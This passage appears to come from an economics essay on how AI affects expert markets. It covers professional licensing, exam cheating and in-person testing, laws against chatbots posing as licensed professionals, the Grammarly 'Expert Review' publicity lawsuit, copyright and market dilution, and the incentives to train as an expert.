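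Private checks are also wasteful, because every client repeats the same one. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) describes this problem in research, where an author sets out an argument once and every reader then has to reconstruct it. If 100 clients each spend 400 dollars checking the same lawyer, they spend 40,000 dollars on information that a single trusted examination could supply for 4 dollars per client.

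### Why a licence can help, and whom

George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how a market can collapse when buyers can't tell good sellers from bad. In an invented example, a town has equal numbers of three kinds of doctor.

| Doctor | Value of a treatment to the patient | Least the doctor will accept |
|---|---|---|
| Quack | 0 | 5 |
| Competent | 60 | 45 |
| Excellent | 100 | 70 |

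Patients who can't tell excellent doctors, competent doctors and quacks apart will pay at most the average value, 53. Excellent doctors leave for other work if they are paid only that much, which lowers the average to 30. Competent doctors then leave too, and nobody will pay for the quacks who remain.

A licence that keeps out quacks raises the average value of a treatment to 80, so the other two kinds of doctor both stay. One treatment from each is worth 160 in total, and the doctors would have accepted 115, so the gain is 45. Akerlof named licensing as one of the institutions that counteract the problem.

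Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) shows that a minimum standard is more likely to help when buyers care a great deal about quality and would get little from a poor service. It also shows that a profession that sets its own standard may well set it too high. If the excellent doctors in the example exclude the competent ones as well, their price rises from 80 to 100, but the total gain falls from 45 to 30 because patients can no longer buy a treatment worth 60 from a competent doctor who would have provided it for 45.

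Milton Friedman, who thought doctors had used licensing in this way, preferred certification. Under certification, an official body says who has passed its test, but anyone may still practise. Patients get the information and keep the cheaper option, though some may ignore the information and come to harm.

### Doctors and quacks

Many American states licensed doctors in the early nineteenth century and then repealed their laws before the Civil War, partly out of hostility to privileged groups. Licensing returned from the 1870s. In 1877 Illinois began requiring practitioners without a degree from an approved school to pass an examination. The historian Paul Starr writes that about 1,400 of the 3,600 people practising there without a degree reportedly left within a year. The Supreme Court upheld a similar West Virginia law in 1889.

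Licensing boards later demanded better schooling. This and the rising cost of teaching scientific medicine helped to close many medical schools. The number of doctors per head fell by about a quarter between 1900 and 1930. Some of the people kept out of medicine were probably dangerous, but five of the seven Black medical schools also closed.

Marc Law and Sukkoo Kim (2005) compared states that adopted licensing at different times in this period and judged that the evidence better supports licensing as a way to inform patients than as a way to limit competition. The evidence about quality is more direct for midwives. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues estimated that requiring midwives to hold a licence, as many states began to do between 1900 and 1940, cut maternal deaths by about 7%.

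Later evidence is less favourable to licensing. Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle (2000) compared the teeth of new Air Force recruits from states with strict and lenient rules for dentists. Stricter rules raised prices and dentists' earnings but didn't give the recruits better teeth. The two sets of findings are compatible because a first licensing law removes the worst practitioners when patients know very little, whereas a tougher examination a century later mostly excludes people who would have done the job adequately.

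### Back to the examination room

If AI can take a licensing test for the candidate, the licence no longer separates skilled people from unskilled ones. Several organisations have responded by returning to in-person testing.

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, a British-based body that had allowed remote examinations since the pandemic, announced in December 2025 that it would end them from March 2026 except in special circumstances. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, said cheating methods were outpacing its safeguards. The council that runs the LSAT, the American law school admission test, announced in August 2025 that most candidates would have to take it in person from August 2026, also because of cheating. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in June 2025 that the company would bring back at least one in-person interview to make sure candidates knew the fundamentals.

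Trial tasks are harder to protect when candidates do them at home. Anthropic had given engineering applicants a take-home task since early 2024 and allowed them to use AI. It reported in January 2026 that Claude Opus 4 had beaten most applicants, and that Claude Opus 4.5 had then matched the best of them within the two-hour limit. The company replaced the task with puzzles unlike anything in the models' training data. These may stay hard for AI for a while, but they resemble the real job less.

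Oral examinations don't have this drawback, because an examiner can ask a candidate to explain her own work. They used to cost too much for large classes. At New York University, Panos Ipeirotis and Konstantinos Rizakos had an AI voice agent examine 36 students for about 25 minutes each, at a total cost of 15 dollars. The cost was this low only because AI asked the questions and helped grade the answers. Most of the students found the oral examination more stressful than a written one.

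These changes help able newcomers, who can again prove their skill without a list of former clients. They are harder on people who live far from a test centre or can't easily travel. An examination without AI also tests slightly different skills from those clients pay for, since most experts will use AI at work. A lawyer who writes well unaided may be poor at spotting mistakes in a memo written by AI.

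### AI that claims to hold a licence

Patients cannot trust a claimed licence if a chatbot can claim one too. California already barred unlicensed people from using titles such as "doctor" to suggest that they may practise. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extended this ban to companies that develop or deploy AI. From 1 January 2026, an AI product and its advertising may not suggest that a licensed human is providing its health advice. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, and the licensing boards can ask a court to stop violations.

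The law protects the title but lets others do the work, much like what Friedman called certification. A chatbot may discuss a patient's symptoms if nothing suggests that a licensed human is answering.

Licensing also affects experts who sell AI clones of themselves. The California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* tells psychologists to label AI-generated content, check whatever they use, and never present it as their own judgment. A psychologist could probably still license a clone of herself, but it couldn't speak as her, and she might face a negligence complaint over answers she hadn't read. That removes much of the reason to pay for her clone instead of a general chatbot.

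Since July 2026, Tennessee has barred AI from presenting itself as a licensed mental health professional, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Nevada and Illinois limit AI's role in providing the care itself (Mondaq's *Artificial Advice Real Liability*).

New York has considered a wider law, covering lawyers, vets and other professions as well as doctors. Its sponsor, Gonzalez (2026), argues in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* that a chatbot should face the same standard as a person who gives harmful advice while pretending to be a doctor. The state Senate passed an amended version on 26 May 2026, with penalties of up to 15,000 dollars a day, according to the law firm Dechert. Operators couldn't escape liability by telling users they were talking to a machine. The amendment removed users' right to sue, and in August Gonzalez introduced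 a new bill on liability for damages, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026).

Critics say the first bill reached well beyond impersonation. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* points out that a company could be liable even if its chatbot never claimed a licence and never hid that it was AI. Such a law would discourage companies from offering free legal memos as well as from letting chatbots pose as lawyers. Licensed lawyers would gain, and so would clients whom a chatbot would have misled, but people who can't afford a lawyer might get no advice at all.

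### Proof that a person did the work

A licence shows that someone may practise, but not that they wrote a particular opinion. Content Credentials, a technical standard that camera makers and software companies support, attach a tamper-evident record to a file of its origin, edits and any use of AI. But an expert could copy out an AI's opinion by hand, and the record would show no AI use. Software that detects AI text isn't reliable proof either, since it missed nearly all the imitations of novelists written by fine-tuned models.

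The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched a "Human Authored" mark for books in January 2025. Authors register a book and sign an agreement that they wrote it, apart from minor uses of AI such as spell-checking. The Guild relies on their word, so a liar can get the mark with the same effort as an honest author. The mark can distinguish the two only if liars expect to be caught and fear the consequences.

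McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, propose asking instead whether the buyer is paying partly for a particular person's judgment, attention or responsibility, even if that person used AI. A lawyer who reads an AI draft, changes its conclusion and accepts liability would pass this test, but one who signs the draft unread would not, though both files might have the same technical record.

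McGurk and Khachaturov's proposal, published in May 2026, would have records state who made the final decision, who is liable and which stages of the work AI did. Workers could take these records from one platform to another, which they usually can't do with reviews today. Outside auditors would examine any system that scores people on how human their work seems. McGurk and Khachaturov also want to avoid constant monitoring, but records that experts write about themselves are easy to fake, and making them hard to fake requires somebody or something to watch the experts work. They acknowledge that platforms may keep any extra money that buyers pay, and that poorer workers may be unable to afford certification.

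Evidence that buyers pay extra for human work comes mostly from art and crafts. McGurk and Khachaturov cite Christoph Fuchs and colleagues, who found that people value a product more when it is labelled "handmade", and Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues, who found that people rate the same picture higher when they think a human made it. In auctions that gave people a reason to bid honestly, Graelin Mandel and Alex Imas found that even slight AI involvement disproportionately lowered an artwork's value. If clients treated advice the same way, an expert who admitted to a little AI help would lose almost as much as one who admitted to a lot, and would have a strong reason to hide it.

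### Experts who turn down a better tool

Some experts may avoid AI to show that they don't need it. Erlei and Meub (2024) tested this in *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets*, with 300 people online in groups of three experts and three clients. One expert in each group diagnosed problems correctly 75% of the time, and the other two did so 50% of the time. Clients could recognise each expert but could not see her ability.

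After ten rounds, experts could rent a decision aid for 10 coins a round, a cost they passed on to clients in the price. An expert who used it properly was right 90% of the time, and clients saw who had rented it. Over the next 15 rounds, the weaker experts rented it 73% of the time and the better ones 45%.

In a second version, paying the same 10 coins raised the expert's own skill to 90%, so not paying was no longer a possible sign of hidden ability. Both kinds of expert paid about equally often, which suggests that the better experts hadn't simply been avoiding the cost.

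Another experiment, with 312 people, compared markets that ran for 15 rounds after the aid arrived with markets that ran for only one. In the longer markets, 90% of weaker experts and 52% of better ones rented the aid as soon as they could. In the one-round markets, the figures were 79% and 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Better experts had less reason to refuse the aid when they had no future clients to impress.

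The signal was less clear to clients than to some of the experts. About half of the clients in the longer markets thought that an expert who rented the aid was more likely to be skilled. The better experts who refused to rent it were mainly those who expected clients to see renting as a sign of less skill.

Refusing the aid did clients little harm in this game, because its price cancelled out its benefit. A client of an honest better expert could expect 57 coins a round whether or not the expert rented it. If the aid had been free, the client could have expected 10 coins more when the expert used it. AI advice today is nearly free, so an expert who avoids it to look skilled may be giving her clients worse advice. A "no AI" label on a doctor's practice could have the same effect.

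### Clients who can see what the AI is for

Clients in Erlei's online markets were reluctant to buy from AI agents, but this reluctance disappeared once experts were liable. About 78% of clients then hired an expert, whether the expert was human or AI. Clients seem to have been paying for protection from cheating, and to have trusted humans more only when they had no other protection.

He then let experts hand their pricing and treatment decisions to an AI agent, and most did. Some could also instruct the agent to maximise their own income, maximise everyone's total income, or share income equally with the client. Clients always saw which experts had used AI, but only some saw the instructions.

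| No liability, experts choose the AI's instructions | Instructions hidden | Instructions disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Clients who hired an expert | 66% | 80% |
| Clients who chose an AI told to maximise the expert's income | 53% | 11% |
| Clients who chose an AI told to maximise total income | 20% | 58% |
| Income earned, as a share of the maximum | 52% | 74% |

Selfish experts did better when instructions were hidden, because their agents set the lowest prices and clients couldn't see why. Disclosing the instructions reversed this. In other markets, where every agent had selfish instructions, disclosure cut the share of clients who hired anyone from 70% to 56%. When experts were liable, disclosure made no significant difference to total income.

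These clients could believe the instructions they read because the experimenter guaranteed them. A real adviser could publish generous instructions and use different ones, so clients would need somebody to check. The experts also didn't know that clients might see their choice, and some would presumably have chosen differently if they had known. But an auditor can at least inspect instructions, which isn't possible with a human adviser's motives.

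### Is checking the new scarce skill?

Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that when AI can do work almost for free, people's capacity to check that work limits useful output. Income would then move to those who can verify work, prove where it came from, or insure it. If so, many experts could make a living by checking the kind of work they used to do.

In their model, the cost of checking a task is

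c = w × t / S

where w is the checker's wage, t is how long it takes for the truth to come out, and S is her experience. A buyer pays for the check only if c is below B, the most he is willing to spend on safety. A programmer sees some errors in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet.

Hiring a more experienced expert can make checking more expensive. If wages rise with experience to the power of 1.5, an expert with twice the experience who works twice as fast earns 2.8 times as much per hour, so the check costs 41% more. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect firms to pay for expert checks where mistakes would cost the firms a lot, as in medicine and finance, and to release unchecked AI work elsewhere. They also expect the best experts to gather in a few large firms that can afford to insure results, which would again favour established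 names.

Software is the best place to test the first step of this theory, because AI already writes much of it. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that when companies buy AI tools without adding reviewers, the backlog moves from writing code to reviewing it. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to an MIT Sloan article of September 2026. A shortage of checking could explain this gap, but downloads didn't rise to match either, so people may not want much more software.

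A shortage also doesn't mean companies will pay experts to fill it. *Beyond Code Generation* predicts that they will automate the checking of low-risk changes and have people check the risky ones. The payments company Stripe reportedly produces more than 1,300 code changes a week with AI agents, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that this figure doesn't show how carefully people review the changes or whether their review ever alters a decision.

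Better AI can reduce the demand for checking. Suppose a mistake in a contract would cost 10,000 dollars, and a lawyer charges 250 dollars to find it. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the expected loss is 500 dollars and the check is worth buying. If the error rate falls to 2%, the expected loss is 200 dollars, which is less than the lawyer's fee. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the same choice for a worker, who can do a task herself, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI without checking. A small change in her ability or the AI's can abruptly change which option she chooses. Demand for expert checkers might therefore grow for some years and then drop quickly in one field after another.

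Machines can do some of the checking too. AI systems now write proofs of major mathematical results in a form that a simple program can verify, so a reader mainly has to check that the theorem is the one they care about. No such program exists for legal or medical advice. Catalini and colleagues warn that using one AI to check another can create false confidence, because both may make the same mistakes. If an AI gets 50 of 1,000 memos wrong, a checker that misses 10% of the errors leaves 5 bad memos, but one that tends to make the same mistakes as the AI and misses 60% leaves 30. Human checkers can also make things worse, as most of the bail judges did when they overruled an algorithm.

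The evidence on pay is mixed. Audit fees have risen in most of Europe even as AI drafts more of the work, which is consistent with a signature becoming more valuable. For Upwork freelancers, who rarely sign for their work, reputation and credentials came to count for less in the work that AI does best. The difference fits Catalini and colleagues' prediction that expert checks survive where mistakes are expensive for the seller. The law requires a qualified human to sign a company's audit, but a client who wants a translation can accept the small risk and skip the check.

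## Legal control of an expert's name and style

A licensing board can act against a chatbot presented as a lawyer, but it can't help a particular lawyer when a company puts her name on its product. She needs a legal right to stop others from using her name without paying her. Otherwise, her licensed clone has to compete with unlicensed ones that carry the same name.

A right over an expert's name is worth less when the imitation is good. The invented adviser earned 100,000 from her clone until a free imitation halved her income. A court order to take her name off the imitation would leave its advice just as good and still free, so clients would still pay her only half as much for content. She would keep whatever she earns from association and from her record. To recover the rest, she would need a right over her style and judgment, which existing law rarely grants.

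### Doctors' names on pills

Nineteenth-century judges had to decide who controls a professional's name because sellers of pills and tonics often printed doctors' names on their labels. English courts already protected traders from imitators. In the 1840s the makers of Day and Martin's blacking, a boot polish, won an injunction against a new firm that used the same two names and matching labels. A Victorian magazine article, available on Dickens Journals Online, describes customers who went to the new firm thinking it was the old one.

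The judge, Lord Langdale, had set out his reasoning in *Perry v Truefitt* (1842), a dispute over hair balm. He doubted that anyone could own a name, but held that nobody may use one to deceive buyers and draw away another person's trade.

In *Clark v Freeman* (1848) this reasoning worked against a doctor. Sir James Clark, Queen Victoria's physician and an authority on tuberculosis, then called consumption, asked Langdale to stop the sale of "Sir J. Clarke's Consumption Pills". Langdale refused, reasoning that Clark didn't sell pills and so lost no trade to the fakes, and that he could sue for libel if they harmed his reputation.

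A doctor could therefore defend his name if he sold pills, but not if he thought selling them was beneath him. Clark was in much the same position as David Taylor-Robinson, who sells nothing related to menopause but appeared in faked TikTok videos recommending a probiotic for it. The case shows that other people could profit from Clark's name while he could neither charge them nor stop them, though it does not show how much the name was worth.

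American judges were not always more willing to help. In *Fowle v. Spear* (1847), reproduced by CounselStack, the court refused an injunction to the maker of "Dr. Wistar's Balsam of Wild Cherry", a secret remedy for ailments from colds to liver complaints.

Later judges were more willing to protect experts' names, though not consistently. In 1867 Lord Cairns remarked that Clark could have won, and in 1891 a New York court stopped a company from advertising throat lozenges with an endorsement from the London throat specialist Sir Morell Mackenzie. But in 1899 an English doctor named Dockrell failed to stop a drinks company from claiming that he prescribed its product, because the jury didn't think the claim was libellous. In 1907 a New Jersey court stopped a company from putting Thomas Edison's name and picture on a painkiller, reasoning that any monetary value in a man's face should belong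 to him.

In 1902 New York's highest court refused to help a young woman whose portrait a flour company had printed on its advertisements. The next year the state legislature banned the use of a living person's name or picture in trade without written consent. England still gives people no general right over the use of their name or picture, but its courts now stop false endorsements. The racing driver Eddie Irvine won a case in 2002 against a radio station that had altered a photograph to put a radio in his hand. The Court of Appeal later awarded him £25,000, the least he would have accepted for a real endorsement.

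### Grammarly's "Expert Review"

The New York law is now at the centre of a dispute over AI imitations. In August 2025 Superhuman, which owns the writing assistant Grammarly, launched a feature called Expert Review for subscribers who paid 12 dollars a month. According to the complaint in *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), the software read a user's draft, picked experts and showed their names beside short comments such as "Sharpen the opening". Users could click to see a longer suggestion "inspired" by the expert, and click again to insert sample text. Superhuman used the names of experts including Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission without asking them.

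In March 2026, the technology news site The Verge found the names of many journalists in the feature. One of them, Newton (2026), describes trying it in *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*. Users couldn't choose an expert. The imitation of John Carreyrou, who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, advised opening with sensory details, which Newton found bland. Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist, said the edits under her name made sentences worse (LegalReader). Newton and Angwin both had reason to dislike the feature, but PC Gamer's *First Grammarly cloned me without permission* points out that published articles don't show how their authors edit, which would also help explain poor advice.

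If the advice was as generic as its critics say, the feature differed from an ordinary chatbot mainly in its use of experts' names, and subscribers got an association with an expert and the appearance of her skill but little of her judgment.

Superhuman first offered to remove experts who emailed to opt out. That helped only people who knew the company was using their names, and the journalists had taken about seven months to find out. On 11 March the company said it was disabling the feature. Angwin sued the same day in federal court in New York on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name Expert Review had used without consent, a group she estimates at hundreds of people or more.

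Her complaint makes four claims. Two rest on California's right of publicity, which lets a person control the commercial use of her identity and exists in both statute and judge-made law. A third relies on the New York statute. The last, unjust enrichment, is a fallback that would make Superhuman give up what it earned from the names. She also asks for damages and an order against further violations. She does not claim copyright infringement, so the case is about the use of her name, not whether an AI may learn from her articles.

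One harm Angwin describes is that a student who gets a bad grade after taking the advice may blame her, though she had nothing to do with it. This kind of harm raises the reputation premium. In an article that Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* quotes, she wrote that she lives by her wits, and called the product "a deepfake of my mind".

Shishir Mehrotra, Superhuman's chief executive, apologised but called the legal claims "without merit". He told Times Higher Education that few people had used the feature and that the company had already announced the feature's withdrawal when Angwin sued (*Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities*, 2026). In a podcast interview, he argued that a company has to use a writer's name to credit her, and that crediting her differs from impersonating her (Wilkins, *CEO Confronted Over Using AI to Clone Real People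 Without Their Consent*). A support page also stated that the experts had no affiliation with Grammarly.

These points matter less because Angwin does not have to prove that users were fooled. Liability under the statutes depends on whether a company used a name commercially without consent. Courts do allow some unauthorised uses, such as a magazine naming an author it reviews, but a reviewer writes about the author, whereas Grammarly sold advice under Angwin's name. That difference weakens the argument Superhuman could make that "inspired by" works like a citation. The early withdrawal and low use may help the company more when a court works out how much it owes.

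The case went to Judge John G. Koeltl (Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc*, 2026), who appears not to have ruled on the merits by early December 2026. In a similar dispute involving people who aren't famous, the people-search company Spokeo has already agreed to a preliminary $10 million settlement over profiles it used to sell subscriptions (Law360's *Spokeo Reaches $10M Settlement In Right Of Publicity Row*).

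Paying experts for their consent may not be expensive. After Grammarly imitated a PC Gamer writer, another AI company offered the writer 2,000 dollars to license a clone. At that price, licensing 500 experts would cost 1 million dollars, and Grammarly puts its yearly revenue at 700 million. Getting experts to agree is harder, since Grammarly's Expert Review drew on several prominent critics of the technology industry. The start-up Rebind pays teachers for commentary on great books, which its software quotes word for word. The philosopher John Kaag recorded 30 hours of commentary on Thoreau's *Walden* for it.

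Even if Angwin wins, Superhuman could offer the same advice without the names. Newton notes that any chatbot will edit a draft in his style on request, and he worries more about systems that use his work without saying so. A right over names could therefore push companies to imitate experts without naming them, which brings the experts no publicity.

### What each body of law covers

Angwin's claims cover only part of what an AI system can copy. Other areas of law cover other parts, but none clearly covers copying someone's judgment without using their name.

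| Body of law | What the expert must show | AI copy under her name | Unnamed copy of her written style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of publicity | Commercial use of her identity without consent | Usually covered | Not covered |
| False endorsement | Buyers are likely to think she approved it | Covered if it misleads buyers | Not covered |
| Copyright | Copying of her text or recordings | Covered only if it copies them | Output not covered; training disputed |
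| New likeness laws | A realistic fake of her face or voice | Covered only if it has her face or voice | Not covered |

The United States has no general federal right of publicity, so protection depends on the state. Angwin told LegalReader that at least 25 states have statutes like New York's.

In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), two voice actors accused the AI company Lovo of selling clones of their voices under the invented names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) explains that a New York federal judge dismissed the false advertising claim because Lovo had truthfully sold the voices as clones. The judge also dismissed the false endorsement claim but let the publicity claims proceed. False advertising and false endorsement laws offer much less protection against an open copy than against a deceptive one. Copyright protects the actors' original recordings but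 not new recordings that imitate them, according to Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025).

Imitating a distinctive voice can also break California law. In 1988 the singer Bette Midler won an appeal against Ford, which had hired a sound-alike for a commercial after she turned down the job. A jury later awarded her $400,000. But a method of drafting contracts rarely identifies a person the way a voice does. Musicians including Jason Isbell are now suing the AI music company Suno over the use of their "identifying attributes" (Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*), and their case may show how far this protection extends.

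Companies can defend some uses of a person's likeness as free speech if they transform it into something new. A court considered this defence in a case about Reface, an app that puts users' faces on celebrities' bodies. The judge let the case continue and held that copyright law doesn't displace publicity claims (Knowing Machines' *Young v. NeoCortext*).

Authors can use copyright law to get money from a company that copies their books unlawfully. Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle claims that it had pirated books to train Claude, and a judge has given final approval, with about 101.5 million for the authors' lawyers (Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*). The settlement covers roughly 500,000 works, so it pays about 3,000 dollars for each (McKool Smith), or 2,800 after the lawyers' share. A famous author's book earns no more than an obscure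 one's, so the payment is not a return to reputation, and it does not compensate authors for imitation of their style.

### New laws on faces and voices

Legislators have responded mainly to deepfakes. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects people's voices, including simulated ones, as well as their names and likenesses. New York has restricted digital replicas of dead performers (HHR Art Law's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025)). In Congress, the NO FAKES Act would create a federal right over realistic digital replicas of a person's voice or appearance. Its sponsors reintroduced it in April 2025, and it appears not to have become law.

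Denmark's government proposed adding a similar right to copyright law in 2025. People would be able to demand the removal of realistic AI imitations of their face or voice shared without their consent, except for parody and satire. The government planned for the law to start on 31 March 2026, but it is unclear whether parliament kept to that date.

These laws would help the doctors in the TikTok videos, but they would do little for Angwin, whose name Expert Review used beside ordinary text, or for a tax lawyer whose memos someone uses to fine-tune a model.

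### Market dilution

Authors have also tried to challenge lawful imitations through the rules on training. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", which courts judge by weighing four factors, including how the copying affects the market for the original. Traditionally, they asked whether people would use the copy in place of the original. In a May 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office argued that they should also consider market dilution, in which a model trained on books can flood the market with different books of the same kind.

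Suppose readers buy 100,000 romance novels a year, spread evenly over 1,000 titles. If AI adds another 1,000 titles that readers like just as much, and total sales stay the same, sales of each original title fall from 100 to 50, even if the new books don't copy a sentence from the old ones.

The Copyright Office admitted that its market dilution argument was new legal ground. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria largely accepted the argument in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by 13 authors whose books Meta had used to train its Llama models, but he ruled for Meta because the authors had offered no real evidence of dilution. He expected AI books to do little harm to a writer as famous as Agatha Christie, but thought they could stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. Freelancers with few reviews are in a similar position, because they lost their best way to stand out once AI could write proposals.

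Judge William Alsup had rejected the argument two days earlier, in the case that led to Anthropic's settlement. He said the authors' complaint was like objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces competing books. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison because one person with a language model can produce far more books than a class of schoolchildren.

A harder objection is that copyright deliberately leaves style and genre free for everyone to use. If an imitation is lawful, the sales an author loses to it may not be a harm that copyright should prevent, and counting them would give authors indirect control over styles they don't own. It is also hard to show that copying one author's novels caused her losses, because a model trained on millions of books would write much the same romances without them. An author has a much better case against a model fine-tuned on her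 books alone, like the models whose writing readers preferred to that of skilled human imitators.

### Would the copy exist without her?

Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, propose a causal test under which an AI output would infringe on a work only if the system couldn't have produced it without that work in its training data. Any other output would be permissible, even if it closely resembled someone's work.

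One model of infringement represents works as points in space. In the simplest version, a system can produce anything that lies between works it has seen. Suppose it has seen five works on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, so it can produce anything from 0 to 10. Without the work at 10 it could reach only 3, so everything beyond 3 infringes on that work. Without the work at 0 it couldn't produce anything below 1, so everything below 1 infringes on that one. No output infringes on the three works in the middle, because removing any one of them leaves the system's range unchanged. Only outputs from 1 to 3, a fifth of the range, are permissible.

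Suppose an imitator uses the system to produce a work at 9, which is then added to the training data as a separate work. Without the original at 10, the system can still reach 9, so the originator's claim shrinks from 7 units to 1 and the permissible share rises from 20% to 80%. The imitator gains no claim, because the system can reach 9 without his work. Liang and Lu prove that adding an infringing work to the data always enlarges what is permissible, so an originator who is slow to enforce her rights can lose most of them.

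They also find that, as works accumulate, nearly everything eventually becomes permissible if very unusual works are rare enough (a "light-tailed" distribution), because there are many routes to each output. This can be slow. With an exponential distribution, one of their light-tailed cases, the most extreme work still controls roughly an eighth of the range after 1,000 works and a fifteenth after a million. If breakthroughs keep arriving (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), the originators' share doesn't vanish. For example, if a quarter of the works beyond any given distance are at least twice that far out, the most extreme work controls about a third of the range on average, however many works there are.

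The test would reward experts whose views differ from everyone else's, such as the economists who confidently disagree with their colleagues. A competent tax adviser who says what most tax advisers say would get nothing. Because the test measures distance from other experts' views rather than quality, a crank at a distance of 10 would have as large a claim as a genius at the same distance.

Experts could claim more by acting together. After the imitator's work arrives, the work at 10 supports a claim of only 1 unit on its own, and the work at 9 supports none. If one group owned both, removing them would cut the system back to 3, so the group could claim 7. This supports class actions and collective licensing, though in this example they would also reward the imitator.

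The test is hard to apply because retraining a large model without one book is usually too expensive. Liang and Lu suggest approximating the effect of retraining, or comparing models that weren't trained on the book. They offer the test as an addition to existing law, and it doesn't determine how much an infringer should pay.

The test would probably not have helped Angwin. A model that had never seen her articles could still generate advice to sharpen the opening, so the advice would not infringe on anyone's work. Publicity laws cover her name whether or not the advice depends on her. The test would cover an unnamed model that reproduces a dissenter's unusual reasoning, but publicity law would not.

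Payment is most practical when someone builds a model from a small, known set of works, such as an expert's archive used to make a clone. Liang and Lu cite a 2024 paper by the economist Joshua Gans, who found that in such cases copyright protection strengthens creators' incentives and benefits society, because the builder can identify the owners and bargain with them. For models trained on much of the web, where an expert's blog posts may be among billions of pages, bargaining in advance isn't feasible and the benefit of protection is uncertain, so Gans considers letting companies train first and compensate the owners they harm.

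## Whether people still train as experts and publish what they know

Most of these legal rights help people who already have a name or an archive. A 22-year-old student considering becoming a tax lawyer has neither, and she has to guess what the profession will pay her over the next thirty years. If enough students decide against it, there will be fewer experts for AI to imitate later. Established experts face a similar but smaller choice whenever they consider publishing something an imitator could use.

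### Training as an investment

Economists treat training as an investment, with costs now and returns later. In an invented example, training takes five years and costs the student 30,000 dollars a year in fees and pay she gives up elsewhere, after subtracting what she earns as a junior. For the next 25 years she earns 20,000 dollars a year more than she would have without the training. At an interest rate of 5%, the costs are worth about 130,000 dollars today and the extra pay about 221,000, so training leaves her about 91,000 better off.

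Her costs were this low partly because firms paid her for junior work, such as first drafts and document review. If AI copies of experienced lawyers do that work instead, her yearly cost might rise to 55,000 dollars. The present value of her costs would then be 238,000 dollars, and she would lose about 17,000 dollars by training. Senior lawyers would still earn what they did before, so their pay alone would not show why students might stay away.

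AI may also make senior pay less certain. If clones let a few experts serve most of the market, the guaranteed 20,000 a year might become a one-in-ten chance of 200,000 a year and otherwise nothing extra. With the old yearly cost of 30,000, the average gain is still 91,000, but one trainee in ten ends up about 2.1 million dollars ahead and the other nine lose 130,000 each.

Whether she takes this gamble depends on how much she minds risk. Suppose that without training she would earn 50,000 dollars a year for 30 years, which is worth about 769,000 dollars today. Suppose also that she values every doubling of her wealth equally, a common way to model moderate caution. She would then value the gamble no more than a guaranteed 742,000 dollars, so she wouldn't train. If she believed her chance of success was one in eight, she would train.

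A little overconfidence is therefore enough to keep people entering the profession. Adam Smith made a similar calculation about lawyers in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He guessed that one law student in twenty would make a living from law, and that the successful ones didn't earn enough to make up for what the rest lost. He thought people entered the profession anyway because they wanted the reputation and trusted their own ability and luck. Students from rich families can afford to lose $130,000, so a profession that pays like a lottery will probably draw more of its members from rich families.

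### Paying for training with junior work

The economist Gary Becker argued that firms won't pay to teach juniors general skills because a rival may hire them away as soon as they are useful. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that employers avoided this loss by giving juniors work that earned money while they learned. A law firm could bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour.

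Garicano and Rayo (2025) work out when this arrangement survives AI in *Training in the Age of AI*. They assume that a junior can't pay for her training in cash and that nobody would believe her promise to pay later. She works for low wages instead, and the senior person spreads out the teaching to get more of her labour. AI raises the amount a junior must know before she is more useful than the software. It can also raise the amount she can produce once fully trained.

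Their result depends on the "expertise leverage ratio", which is the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who only just outperforms AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is sure to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is below e, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end the career path.

A simplified version of the argument shows where e comes from. Suppose a fully trained lawyer produces 100 a year, and both sides discount the future at 10% a year. The junior can leave at any time and sell what she already knows. To keep her, the senior lawyer must leave enough untaught that finishing is worth as much to her as leaving. With t years to go, she can therefore know only enough to produce

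100 × e^(−0.1t)

a year. He keeps what she produces during training, so a training period of T years is worth 100 × T × e^(−0.1T) to him when it starts. That is largest when T is 10. A junior with ten years to go can produce 100/e, or about 37, so he teaches her that much at once and the rest over ten years.

If AI alone can do work worth 37 a year or less, the expert can carry on as before. If it can do work worth 50 a year, a junior is no use to him until she can produce that much, and he has only about seven years of teaching left to sell.

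| What AI produces alone (trained lawyer = 100) | Ratio | Years of training | Senior lawyer's gain, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 or less | 2.72 or more | 10 | 100% |
| 50 | 2 | 6.9 | 94% |
| 67 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 73% |
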